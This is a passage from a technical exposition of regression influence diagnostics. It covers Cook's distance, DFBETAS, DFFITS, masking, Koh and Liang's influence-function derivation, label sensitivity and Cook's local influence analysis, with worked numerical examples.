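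Deleting a case can shift any single coefficient, or the predicted mean at any setting of the predictors, by at most √(pD) times its standard error. In all four of Cook's cases, this limit is 3 standard errors.

Cook's first real example was a dataset, compiled by James Longley, that relates American employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. Three of the sixteen years stand out:

| Year | Absolute studentised residual | h/(1 − h) | Cook's distance |
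|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 1962 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 0.47 |
| 1956 | 1.83 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The year 1956 has the largest studentised residual and 1962 has the largest variance ratio, but 1951 has the largest distance because it is fairly high on both. Neither measure alone would have identified it. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. He wrote that deleting it moves the estimated coefficients to the edge of a 35% confidence region. This looks like a mistake, since its distance of 0.61 corresponds to about 26% with 7 and 9 degrees of freedom.

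The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* include a regression of reported weight on measured weight for 183 people who exercised regularly, with separate lines for men and women. Someone had wrongly entered one woman's measured weight as 166 kg. Her leverage was 0.714, against an average of 0.022, and her Cook's distance was 85.9, against 0.065 for the next largest. With the error, women's reported weight appeared to rise by only 0.27 kg for each measured kilogram, compared with 0.93 kg after correction. The same error hardly changes the coefficients in a regression of measured weight on reported weight, because the woman's reported weight was close to the average for women and so had little leverage. But it increases the scatter around the line, reducing the share of variance explained from 97% to 70%.

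### DFBETAS, DFFITS and their cutoffs

Cook's distance is a single number, and an analyst may care about one coefficient in particular. Welsch and Kuh's draft was a forerunner of the 1980 textbook *Regression Diagnostics*, which they wrote with David Belsley and which made two further measures standard. DFBETAS is the change in coefficient j in units of its standard error:

DFBETAS = (θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ⱼ₍ᵢ₎)/(s₍ᵢ₎ √cⱼ),

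where cⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ and s₍ᵢ₎ is the residual standard deviation estimated without case i. DFFITS is the change in the case's own fitted value, scaled in the same way:

DFFITS = (ŷ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎)/(s₍ᵢ₎ √h) = t₍ᵢ₎ √(h/(1 − h)),

where ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the case's fitted value after its deletion and t₍ᵢ₎ is the studentised residual with s₍ᵢ₎ in place of s. Apart from that substitution, squaring DFFITS and dividing by p gives Cook's distance. Leaving the case out of the standard deviation prevents a gross outlier from inflating the scale against which the analyst judges it. In the five-point example the other four points fit perfectly, so s₍ᵢ₎ is zero at x = 10 and DFFITS is infinite.

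The usual cutoffs are 2p/n for leverage, 2/√n for DFBETAS and 2√(p/n) for DFFITS. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch also suggested a fixed cutoff of 2 for DFBETAS, according to SAS's *The REG Procedure*, a software manual. For Cook's distance, Saylor Academy gives 1 as the common rule of thumb, whereas *Regression and DFBETAS* (2023), a blog post, lists 4/(n − p). In Longley's data, 4/(n − p) is 0.44, which flags 1951 and 1962, but a cutoff of 1 flags no years.

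These numbers are roughly the size theory predicts. A case with average leverage and a studentised residual of 2 has a DFFITS of about 2√(p/n), and in ordinary data about one studentised residual in twenty is outside ±2. A cutoff that shrinks as the sample grows will therefore flag some cases in almost any large dataset, however clean. With 1,000 cases, 2/√n is 0.063, so a case can be flagged for moving a coefficient by about a sixteenth of a standard error, which would rarely change a conclusion. A fixed cutoff flags nothing in large samples, even when some cases matter much more than the rest.

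Comparing Cook's distance with an F distribution does not make it a significance test. The F distribution describes how far an estimate might be from the true coefficients, while Cook's distance compares two estimates computed from nearly the same data. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes call the choice of the 10% region arbitrary. Welsch and Kuh had similar doubts about formal tests, which they thought put too much emphasis on residuals, and preferred to compare each diagnostic value with the rest of its series. It seems most sensible to use the cutoffs as lines on a plot, since a value of 85.9 stands out from one of 0.065 without a formal rule.

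Welsch and Kuh's example, a regression of savings rates in 50 countries on age structure, income and growth, shows why it helps to look at several measures. Zambia had the most extreme residual but no large effect on the coefficients. The United States had high leverage but also changed the coefficients little, presumably because it agreed with the pattern in the other countries. Such a case makes the estimates more precise. Libya and Japan had high leverage and did move the coefficients, although their studentised residuals were below 2. At this point in the analysis, the colleague who had collected the data told them that he had found an error in the figures for Japan.

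### Logistic regression

These shortcuts are exact because the squared error is quadratic. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended them to logistic regression, where the response is 0 or 1 and the probability of a 1 is π = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)). The maximum likelihood estimate has no closed formula, so software finds it by Newton's method, which solves a weighted least-squares problem at each step. Refitting without one case would mean running these steps again. Breheny explains in course slides on regression that extending the explicit shortcuts from the linear case therefore requires an approximation.

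Pregibon's approximation starts at the full fit and takes a single Newton step towards the fit without case i. At θ̂ the terms x(y − π) sum to zero over all cases, so without case i they sum to −x(y − π). The curvature matrix is XᵀVX, where V is diagonal with entries v = π(1 − π), and the deletion subtracts vxxᵀ from it. The rank-one formula then gives the one-step change in the coefficients as

−(XᵀVX)⁻¹x (y − π)/(1 − h), with h = v xᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹x.

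This has the same form as in linear regression, including the factor 1/(1 − h). But leverage now depends on the fitted probabilities, and so indirectly on the responses.

A logistic regression with only an intercept shows how inaccurate the one-step approximation can be. Suppose 2 of 10 responses are 1s. The estimated log odds are log(2/8) = −1.386, and deleting one of the 1s lowers them by 0.693, to log(1/8) = −2.079. The one-step formula predicts a fall of 0.556, and the plain derivative, which omits the leverage factor, predicts 0.5. If only one of the 10 responses is a 1, deleting it sends the log odds to minus infinity, but the one-step formula predicts a fall of just 1.11. The approximation can thus be badly wrong for the cases an analyst most wants to find, though in this example it would still rank the lone 1 far above any of the 0s.

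Pregibon stressed that the diagnostics were essentially "free for the asking", since they use only quantities that the fitting program has already computed. His example, which SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* still uses, was a set of 39 tests of whether the volume and rate of a person's air intake caused the blood vessels in the skin of the digits to narrow.

### Masking

Add a second point at x = 10 with response 5 to the earlier example. Four points now lie on y = x, and two identical points lie far below it. The least-squares slope is 0.375. Deleting either bad point raises it only to 0.4, because the other holds the line down, while deleting both raises it to 1. Statisticians call this masking. Here it deceives every measure that removes one case at a time:

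| Point | Leverage | Studentised residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.37 | −1.45 | 0.61 |
| x = 2 | 0.28 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| x = 3 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| x = 4 | 0.18 | 1.59 | 0.28 |
| x = 10, first | 0.48 | −0.40 | 0.07 |
| x = 10, second | 0.48 | −0.40 | 0.07 |

Cook's distance for a bad point has fallen from 17.25 to 0.07, and the good point at x = 1 now has the largest distance. An analyst who repeatedly deleted the case with the largest distance and refitted would remove the good point at x = 1 and then the good point at x = 2.

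Welsch and Kuh met a milder version of this problem in the savings data. Jamaica attracted little notice until they removed Libya, and then it had the largest effect on the coefficients of any remaining country. Both countries had grown much faster than the others. Removing countries one at a time worked in this case because Libya stood out enough to be removed first.

Testing every possible group is usually impractical. Fifty countries form a manageable 1,225 pairs, but more than ten billion groups of ten. Welsch and Kuh suggested looking for large correlations between residuals, which come from the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix. The highest squared correlation in their data, between Libya and Jamaica, was only 0.173, which was a weak clue. For the two identical points, the correlation is −0.92, which would be hard to miss. In 1986, Cook himself criticized relying on deletion and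 presented a method that varies the weights of many cases together.

A robust fit can also reveal the pair. Least trimmed squares, with the two largest residuals trimmed, fits the four good points exactly and leaves both bad points with residuals of −5.

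## The formula for reweighting one training example

The exact shortcuts for linear regression and Pregibon's approximation for logistic regression both come from a derivative that exists for a much wider class of models. The general formula, which Koh and Liang credit to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), takes only a few lines to derive.

Write θ̂(ε) for the parameters that minimise the reweighted risk, R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At ε = 0 they are the original fit, θ̂. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

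∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This first-order condition holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too. By the chain and product rules,

[∇²R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂(ε))] dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the term with ε∇²L disappears and ∇²R is the Hessian H, which leaves H dθ̂/dε = −∇L(z, θ̂). Hence

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Giving an example more weight pushes the parameters down the gradient of that example's loss, and H⁻¹ converts the push into a displacement. The displacement is large in directions where the risk is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated change in the parameters is H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n.

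The effect on a test loss takes one more use of the chain rule. The loss on a test example changes at the rate of its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

dL(z_test, θ̂(ε))/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Because H is symmetric, we can compute H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test example, then find each training example's influence on that test loss with a single dot product with the training example's gradient. This avoids much of the computation when the model has millions of parameters.

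### What the derivation assumes

| Assumption | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| θ̂ is a stationary point, where the gradient of R is zero | The first-order condition at ε = 0 |
| R and L(z, θ) have two continuous derivatives near θ̂ | Differentiating the condition |
| H is invertible | Solving for dθ̂/dε |
| The losses are convex and R is strictly convex | Treating the solution as the refitted model |

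The derivation also took for granted that θ̂(ε) exists and is differentiable. Both follow from the first three assumptions by applying the implicit function theorem to the first-order condition. The theorem implies that for every ε in some interval around zero, there is exactly one solution close to θ̂, and that this solution varies smoothly with ε. Koh and Liang get the same formula from a Taylor expansion, which they admit is not fully rigorous. In that derivation, they assume that θ̂(ε) approaches θ̂ as ε goes to zero.

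The theorem doesn't give the width of the interval, so −1/n may lie outside it. It also doesn't guarantee that the solution is a minimum, let alone the one that retraining would find. However, if every example's loss is convex and R is strictly convex, the reweighted risk is strictly convex for every ε above −1/n. Any solution of the first-order condition is then the only minimum, so it must be the refitted model.

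The guarantee can fail at −1/n itself, because the remaining examples may not determine the parameters. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to three points, two of which have x = 0. Only the third point constrains the slope, so the fitted line passes through it. The gradient of its loss is then zero, so the formula gives it no influence, but without it every slope fits equally well.

If the Hessian is not invertible, a small ε can move the minimum by much more than ε. For example, if R(θ) = θ⁴ and the reweighted example's loss has slope 1 near zero, the new minimum is at −(ε/4)^(1/3). An ε of 0.000004 then moves the minimum by 0.01, or 2,500 times ε, and the derivative of the minimum's position with respect to ε is infinite at ε = 0.

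A smaller source of confusion is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang include the penalty in L, so in their version removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. Deep networks violate most of the assumptions in the table, as researchers began to document in detail in 2019.

### Three points and one slope

Fitting the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5), with half the squared error as the loss, gives a slope of Σxy/Σx² = 20/14 = 1.429. Without the third point the slope is 5/5 = 1, so removing that point changes the slope by −0.429.

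The line passes through 4.286 at x = 3, leaving a residual of 0.714. The gradient of the third point's loss is −3 × 0.714 = −2.143, and H is 14/3. The derivative of the slope is therefore 2.143/(14/3) = 0.459, and multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change of −0.153. The estimate has the right sign but is just over a third of the true change. The point's leverage is h = 9/14, and dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives the exact change, −0.429.

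In this example the whole path has a formula,

θ̂(ε) = (20 + 45ε)/(14 + 27ε).

The denominator reaches zero at ε = −0.519, where the risk has no curvature and no minimum. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −0.333, almost two thirds of the way there, so we should expect a linear approximation at ε = 0 to be inaccurate.

Newton's method would give the exact answer here because the loss is quadratic. A Newton step replaces the function to be minimised with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. At the slope of 1.429, the summed loss of the first two points has a gradient of 2.143, because the three points' gradients add up to zero, and a curvature of 1² + 2² = 5. The step to the new minimum is therefore −2.143/5 = −0.429.

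The influence formula uses the same gradient but divides it by 14, the curvature of all three points. It removes the third point's pull on the slope but leaves in place the third point's resistance to any change. In general, the Newton step for removing z is

[H − ∇²L(z, θ̂)/n]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)/n,

and the influence formula omits the second term in the brackets. Koh and Liang's derivation passes through this expression, written for a general ε, before they drop the terms of higher order. They also describe their final formula as a single Newton step, which is easy to misread, since the step uses the Hessian of the full data.

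*Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) notes that the Newton step is exact whenever the objective without the example is quadratic. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), the step is also exact for any other reweighting in linear regression. For other losses it is only approximate, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) expect it to be very accurate if the Hessian changes slowly.

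The Newton step takes more computation than the influence formula because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every example removed, rather than one for the whole dataset. This hardly matters in linear and logistic regression, where each example's second-derivative matrix has rank one, so the two estimates differ only by the factor 1/(1 − h). In a neural network, an example's matrix generally has higher rank, so no single factor corrects the influence estimate.

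Even an exact change in the parameters doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a test loss. The table compares three ways of computing the change in loss when the third point is removed:

| Loss measured on | Influence formula | Exact change in slope times gradient of the loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test point at (4, 4) | −1.05 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| The removed point, (3, 5) | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.74 |

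A tangent to a convex loss never lies above it, so a linear approximation overstates decreases in the loss and understates increases. At the test point, the influence formula does better than the supposedly better Newton estimate because its two errors partly cancel, but on the removed point's own loss they add up. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) works out the removed point's case for linear regression, as part of a study of whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. With half the squared error as the loss, a residual e and leverage h, the influence estimate is e²h and the Newton estimate is e²h/(1 − h). Both omit a term equal to half of e²h²/(1 − h)². Recomputing the test loss at the new parameters removes the error from the linear approximation, and for one test example it takes a single evaluation of the model.

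### Changing an example instead of removing it

To replace an example z with another, z′, move a weight ε from one to the other by minimising R(θ) + εL(z′, θ) − εL(z, θ). The same derivation gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

Replacing an example completely corresponds to ε = 1/n. (Koh and Liang print −1/n in front of the difference between the two influences. This must be a slip, since the sign is right again in the next formula they derive.) The two examples don't have to be similar, because the weight changes gradually, not the content. The formula can therefore handle changing a word in a sentence or a class label.

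If the input x consists of continuous features and the change δ is small, the difference between the gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ, where ∇ₓ∇L holds the derivatives of the gradient with respect to each feature. The parameters then change by about

−H⁻¹[∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ/n.

Multiplying by the gradient of a test loss gives one number for each feature of the training example, such as each pixel of an image. The number measures how much a small change to that feature would raise or lower the test loss. An attacker who wants to corrupt a prediction can change each feature in the direction that raises the loss.

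For a changed label, z′ has the same input as z and a new response. The table applies the formulas to the third of the three points:

| Change to the point (3, 5) | Curvature afterwards, Σx² | Estimated change in slope | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 5 | −0.153 | −0.429 |
| Add a second copy | 23 | 0.153 | 0.093 |
| Move x from 3 to 4 | 21 | −0.357 | −0.238 |
| Change y from 5 to 3 | 14 | −0.429 | −0.429 |

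In each row, the exact change is the estimate multiplied by 14 and divided by the new curvature. The formula underestimates the effect of removing an example and overestimates the effect of adding one. For an addition, multiplying the estimate by 1/(1 + h) corrects the error. The formula is exact when only the response changes, because the curvature of a squared error does not depend on y.

The formula for small changes in x predicts −0.255 for the move from 3 to 4, which is closer to the true change than the replacement formula's −0.357. This is luck, because the formula assumes a tiny move and this one is a full unit. For a move of 0.1, it predicts −0.0255, and the true change is −0.0254.

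The curvature of the logistic loss doesn't depend on the label either, only on the fitted probability. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) studies rankings computed from pairwise comparisons, using a form of logistic regression. It corrects for leverage when dropping or adding a comparison, but needs no such correction when reversing the winner. For a reversed label, the influence formula is the same as the Newton step, although the result is no longer exact.

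### Influence as label sensitivity times the residual

Changing an example's weight and changing its label are closely related. Let f be the model's output for the example, which is the predicted value under squared error and the log odds under logistic loss. For both losses, the gradient is −r∇f, where r is the residual. (In the logistic case, r is the 0 or 1 label minus the fitted probability.) Raising the example's weight adds a multiple of −r∇f to the gradient of the risk. Raising its label by one unit adds the same multiple of −∇f. The parameters respond to both through the same matrix, −H⁻¹, so the two effects differ only by the factor r:

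influence = label sensitivity × residual.

Geertsema and Geertsema proved this identity. Label sensitivity is the derivative of a prediction with respect to one training label, and influence is the derivative of the same prediction with respect to the example's weight, which is 1 in the original fit. The identity requires a stationary point and an invertible Hessian, but not convexity. It still holds when a matrix that is easier to work with replaces the Hessian, provided that both sides use the same one. A classifier with several classes has one residual and one label sensitivity per class, and the influence is the sum over classes of their products.

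In the three-point example, the slope's sensitivity to the third response is 3/14 = 0.214. Multiplying this by the residual of 0.714 gives 0.153, the size of the estimated change in slope from removing the third point. Refitting with the third response moved down by 0.714 to the line, at 4.286, changes the slope by exactly −0.153. The estimate is too small because removing the point has the same effect on the slope as moving its response down by 2, to 3, the value that the other two points predict.

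The identity fails for some losses. Under absolute error, or in the linear part of Huber's loss, a small change in the response does not change the fit, so the label sensitivity is zero. Changing the example's weight can still change the fit, but multiplying the label sensitivity by the residual gives an influence of zero.

As a model fits its training data more closely, its residuals shrink, and influence shrinks with them as long as the label sensitivities stay bounded. If a logistic model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual has size 0.01. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the residual has size 0.5, and the example has fifty times the influence, other things being equal. In a model that passes exactly through every training point, every influence is zero.

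This is correct for small changes in weight, because giving more weight to an example that the model already fits perfectly doesn't change the model. But it can be very misleading about removing the example. In the earlier regression, the high-leverage point at x = 10 had a residual of only −0.4, yet deleting it changed the slope more than twelve times as much as the derivative predicted. A small influence may mean that the other examples agree with the point, or that including the point shifted the model to fit it, and the influence alone isn't enough to tell which.

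Small residuals also make influence a poor guide to what would happen if a label changed. Geertsema and Geertsema trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, altered one training label at a time, and continued training from the fitted parameters. They scored each method by how well it predicted the resulting shifts in the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average shift. On all three datasets, label sensitivity scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while influence scored below zero. Influence did poorly on these datasets mainly because it often predicted shifts in the wrong direction. About half the residuals were negative, and each negative residual reverses the predicted shift. The correlation between influence's predicted shifts and the actual shifts was between −0.08 and 0.03.

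Shrinkage was clearer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The classifier assigned a probability of about 0.92 to the correct class of a typical training image, and the shifts predicted from influence had only a tenth of the spread of the real ones. Influence also predicts the same shift whether a 7 is relabeled as a 1 or as a 4. Label sensitivity scored 0.92 here, while influence scored −0.20.

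A more practical test used house prices in California, where the census had recorded every value above $500,000 as $500,001. Geertsema and Geertsema asked how the predictions would change if these values had been 20% higher. Compared with a refit, label sensitivity scored 0.99 and influence scored 0.24.

They do not consider any of this a flaw in influence, which is meant to measure only sensitivity to weights. But people also use it to choose which labels to change. In 2023, for instance, Brianna Richardson and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on a measure of fairness, then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked ones. Koh and Liang's replacement formula would suit that purpose better because it uses the gradient at the new label. For squared and logistic loss, it equals the label sensitivity times the change in the label, so the residual cancels.

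## 1986: Cook's local influence analysis

An analyst might have weights, labels or features slightly wrong, often for many cases at once. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) proposed a single method for studying small changes to any part of a statistical model. He believed that models are nearly always wrong in detail, so it is a bad sign if a minor change alters the conclusions.

Deletion is a poor test of this because it treats each case as having either the variance the model assumes or infinite variance, in which case it carries no information. An analyst might instead suspect that the true variances range from half to twice the assumed value, σ². Cook thought variation of this size would often go undetected. A case with weight w has variance σ²/w, so these variances correspond to weights between ½ and 2.

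Cook also had practical objections to the influence curve. To turn it into a diagnostic, an analyst must construct it, choose one of several sample versions, and choose a norm that reduces a vector to a single number. In the published discussion of the paper, Frank Critchley replied that the new method required similar choices and should supplement the influence curve, not replace it. Cook answered that when inference is based on the likelihood, one should study the likelihood directly.

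### The influence graph

Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the original model, and collect the possible modifications in a vector ω. Its components could be case weights, errors in a predictor or anything else that the analyst can write into the model. One value, ω₀, stands for no change. If θ̂_ω maximises the likelihood of the modified model, the likelihood displacement is

LD(ω) = 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ̂_ω)].

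The likelihood displacement (LD) measures how much worse the modified estimate fits under the original model. Its size can be judged against the usual large-sample confidence region, which contains every θ for which 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ)] is below a chi-squared quantile. For linear regression with known error variance, the LD from deleting a case equals pD, where p is the number of coefficients and D is Cook's distance.

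The influence graph is the surface that LD(ω) traces as ω varies. Nobody can inspect this surface when ω has dozens of components, so Cook studied its shape close to ω₀. LD is zero at ω₀ and never negative, so the surface is flat there and the first informative quantity is its curvature.

To derive it, take the negative log density as the loss, so that the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at θ̂ is −nH. Let Δ hold the mixed second derivatives of the modified log-likelihood, with one row per parameter and one column per component of ω. Differentiating the first-order condition for θ̂_ω, as in the derivation for a single example, gives

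dθ̂_ω/dω = (nH)⁻¹Δ.

Close to θ̂ the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, so LD(ω) ≈ (θ̂_ω − θ̂)ᵀ nH (θ̂_ω − θ̂). Now move a distance a from ω₀ in the direction of a unit vector d. The parameters move by about a(nH)⁻¹Δd, and substituting this gives

LD ≈ a² dᵀMd, where M = Δᵀ(nH)⁻¹Δ.

The normal curvature in direction d is the second derivative of this expression with respect to a, which is C = 2dᵀMd.

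Let λₖ be the eigenvalues of M and vₖ the matching unit eigenvectors. Then dᵀMd = Σ λₖ(vₖᵀd)², and the squares (vₖᵀd)² add up to 1. The curvature is therefore twice a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it is largest when d is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. When ω holds the case weights, the large elements of this eigenvector belong to the cases whose joint reweighting moves the fit most, and their signs show which weights rise while others fall.

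For case weights in linear regression, the entry of M for cases i and j is eᵢhᵢⱼeⱼ/σ², where eᵢ is the residual for case i and hᵢⱼ is an entry of the hat matrix. If two cases are identical and the direction that changes only one of their weights has curvature c, the direction that changes both weights equally has curvature 2c.

For a simple random sample with an estimated variance, the eigenvector is proportional to the residuals and the largest curvature is always 2. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the eigenvector's element for the 10 is 0.85. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 leaves the curvature at 2 and raises the element only to 0.89. Cook used 2 as a rough benchmark, but he advised looking at the eigenvector whatever the curvature.

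In one of Cook's examples, observers had estimated the sizes of 45 flocks of snow geese by eye, and aerial photographs gave the true counts. The largest curvature was 14.37. Flocks with large residuals had large elements in the corresponding eigenvector, with opposite signs for positive and negative residuals. This happened because the scatter grew with flock size, but the regression had wrongly assumed that it was constant.

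### Two cases with the same Cook's distance

If only one case's weight changes, the curvature is

C = 2e²h/σ² = 2(1 − h)² pD,

where h is the case's leverage. Cook compared a case A with leverage 0.95 and a case B with leverage 0.01, both with pD = 3.5. He printed curvatures of about 0.02 and 6.9, and the formula confirms them, giving 0.0175 and 6.86. The whole influence graph also has a formula in this situation, which Critchley supplied in the discussion:

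LD(w) = pD × [(1 − h)(1 − w)/(1 − h(1 − w))]².

| Weight on the case | Likelihood displacement, case A | Likelihood displacement, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Deleting either case has the same effect. But halving the weight of case A barely changes the fit, because its high leverage keeps the fit close to it until it has little weight left. Doubling the weight of case B moves the fit nearly as far as deleting it. Case A therefore matters only if it might be a gross error, but the exact variance of case B matters too.

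The derivative does not reliably predict the effect of deleting high-leverage cases. That was a defect when the goal was to predict deletions, but Cook treated the discrepancy as information about a different question. Since the curvature C can't exceed 2pD, a case with a large curvature must also have a large effect when deleted, but the reverse does not hold.

However, the example exaggerates the practical need for the new measure. The stated constants imply a residual of about 0.1σ for case A and 18.5σ for case B, a difference that any residual plot would reveal. The difference between the measures also shrinks in large samples if every leverage becomes small. *A diagnostic procedure based on local influence* proves that, for case weights and independent observations, the local measure and Cook's distance are asymptotically equivalent.

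### Changing weights, responses or predictors

The choice of ω matters more than the choice between curvature and deletion. In the earlier masking example, where two identical bad points at x = 10 hide each other, three perturbations give three different pictures:

- Case weights: multiply each case's log-likelihood by ωᵢ, starting from 1.
- Responses: replace yᵢ with yᵢ + σωᵢ. M is then the hat matrix, so the curvature for a single case is 2h. The nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so no direction stands out as the largest.
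- Predictor: replace xᵢ with xᵢ + sωᵢ, where s is a chosen scale. The leading eigenvector is proportional to e − θ̂₁r, where θ̂₁ is the slope and r is what remains of the predictor after regressing it on the other columns. Here r is x minus its mean.

| Point | Weights: element of leading eigenvector | Response: curvature, 2h | Predictor: element of leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
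| x = 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| x = 3 | −0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| x = 4 | −0.62 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| x = 10, first | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.57 |
| x = 10, second | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.57 |

Reweighting all the cases together doesn't reveal the bad pair, because the local measure depends on the residuals and both points have small ones. Perturbing the predictor exposes the pair. The two points have the largest elements, with the same sign, so shifting both in the same direction strongly affects the fit.

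Something similar happened in Cook's data on 19 rats, where one rat had an anomalous drug dose, a leverage of 0.85 and a Cook's distance of 0.93. These figures imply a curvature of only about 0.2 for that rat's case weight. When Cook perturbed body weight and dose instead, the largest element of the eigenvector always belonged to that rat's dose. Perturbing a predictor can therefore identify the suspicious value within a case, while a deletion measure can identify only the case as a whole.

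In the discussion, Anthony Atkinson challenged Cook to find 20 bad observations among 50. Cook reported that the eigenvector for case weights identified up to five or six bad cases alongside 30 good ones, but failed when the share of bad cases was larger. *Local Conditional Influence* (Poon and Poon, 2007) later introduced a conditional version of the curvature for studying masking.

Curvature can also show that an apparent instability is harmless. Rounding errors in the last digit of Longley's employment data leave only one stable significant digit in the coefficients, but Cook found a maximum curvature of 0.18, because even large changes in the estimates barely change the likelihood.

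### The scaling objection

Robert Loynes, who opened the discussion, pointed out that the curvature depends on how the analyst writes the perturbation. If the case weights are (1 + ω)/2 instead of ω, each unit of ω changes a weight by half as much, and every curvature falls to a quarter of its former value. The effect of scale was large in the rat data, where the maximum curvature rose from 2.8 to 36 as Cook raised the assumed scale of the dose errors from 0.01 to 0.04 and kept the scale for body weight fixed.

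Other discussants had related doubts. Tony Lawrance was "slightly mystified by the sanctity of two" as a benchmark, and P. Prescott noted that any benchmark must change with the number of components in ω. David Cox warned that ordinary distance between values of ω has to be meaningful. Richard Beckman suggested scaling errors in each predictor by its range or standard deviation, but worried that an analyst could keep trying perturbations until one looked influential. He was also unsure what to do about a locally influential case, since the natural response to a case flagged by a deletion measure had been to remove it.

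Cook replied that applying the same smooth transformation to every component of ω leaves the leading eigenvector unchanged and multiplies all the curvatures by a known factor. The same factor converts the benchmark, which becomes ½ for Loynes's weights. Rescaling the components by different amounts changes the eigenvector, but Cook thought it should, because the analyst is then studying a different perturbation. This argument answers the objection only for analysts who know how large an error to expect in each component.

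Poon and Poon (1999), in *Conformal normal curvature and assessment of local influence*, removed the common factor by dividing by the overall size of M:

B = dᵀMd/√(tr M²),

where tr M², the trace of M², is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. B lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying M by a constant does not change it. But B no longer measures whether the influence is large, only how much of it lies in one direction. For a simple random sample M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so B is 1 in the leading direction whatever the data. Nor does the division help when the components of ω have different scales.

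Replacing LD with another quantity, such as one coefficient or a test statistic, creates a further problem. The graph then usually has a nonzero slope at ω₀, and the curvature formula includes that slope. Fung and Kwan (1997), in *A Note on Local Influence Based on Normal Curvature*, showed that just changing the units of such a quantity can lead to ambiguous conclusions. The conformal version has the same weakness.

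Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007) gave a more complete reply in *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis*. They hold θ fixed, treat ω as the unknown parameter of the modified model, and compute the Fisher information matrix G for ω, which measures how easily a change in ω could be detected from data. Each diagonal entry of G measures how strongly one component of ω disturbs the model, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much the components overlap. A good perturbation has G equal to a constant times the identity matrix, so that all components disturb the model equally and no two overlap.

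If G does not have this form, an analyst can rescale ω, which amounts to dividing the curvature by dᵀGd. Under Loynes's change of weights, the curvature and dᵀGd both fall to a quarter of their original values, so their ratio stays the same. For quantities whose slope at ω₀ is not zero, Zhu and colleagues add a measure based on the first derivative, also divided by dᵀGd.

In ordinary linear regression, the usual perturbations of weights, variances and responses already pass the test. Perturbing every predictor of every case separately fails it because changes to a case's predictors affect the model only through that case's mean response, so most components of the perturbation are redundant.

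The correction changed which children stood out in a study of 298 infants with 3,176 growth measurements. Zhu and colleagues perturbed each child's covariance matrix and used G to show that the size of the perturbation was proportional to the child's number of visits. After they rescaled the perturbation, four children stood out. Two of them, one with only four visits and the other with five, had not stood out before, although their measurements departed substantially from the fitted curves.

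Critchley, Atkinson and colleagues (2001), in *Influence analysis based on the case sensitivity function*, had instead treated case weights as probabilities and defined the size and direction of a move from one set of probabilities to another. Neither approach determines whether to perturb the weights or the predictors, so Beckman's worry about trying one scheme after another still applies.

### Current use

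Statisticians who propose a new regression model now often include a local influence analysis. They derive Δ for the new likelihood, compute the leading eigenvector, and plot its elements against the case numbers. *Weighted Beta Regression for Modeling Bounded Data* does this for perturbations of the weights and responses. *Flexible modeling of nonnegative continuous data* (2026) also describes a plot of total local influence, which Emmanuel Lesaffre and Geert Verbeke proposed in 1998. Total local influence is the curvature from perturbing one case at a time, so it can miss joint effects that the eigenvector would show.

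The conformal version is common too. *Stability Analysis and Local Influence Diagnostics for an Extreme-Value Regression Model* (2025), which models wind gusts, uses it because the ordinary curvature has no upper limit to judge a value against. *Novel Influence Diagnostics in Multistate Models for Breast Cancer* replaces the likelihood with a more general fitting criterion and divides by the trace of M instead of √(tr M²). The values for the individual cases then sum to 1, and *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) interprets each as a share of the total influence.

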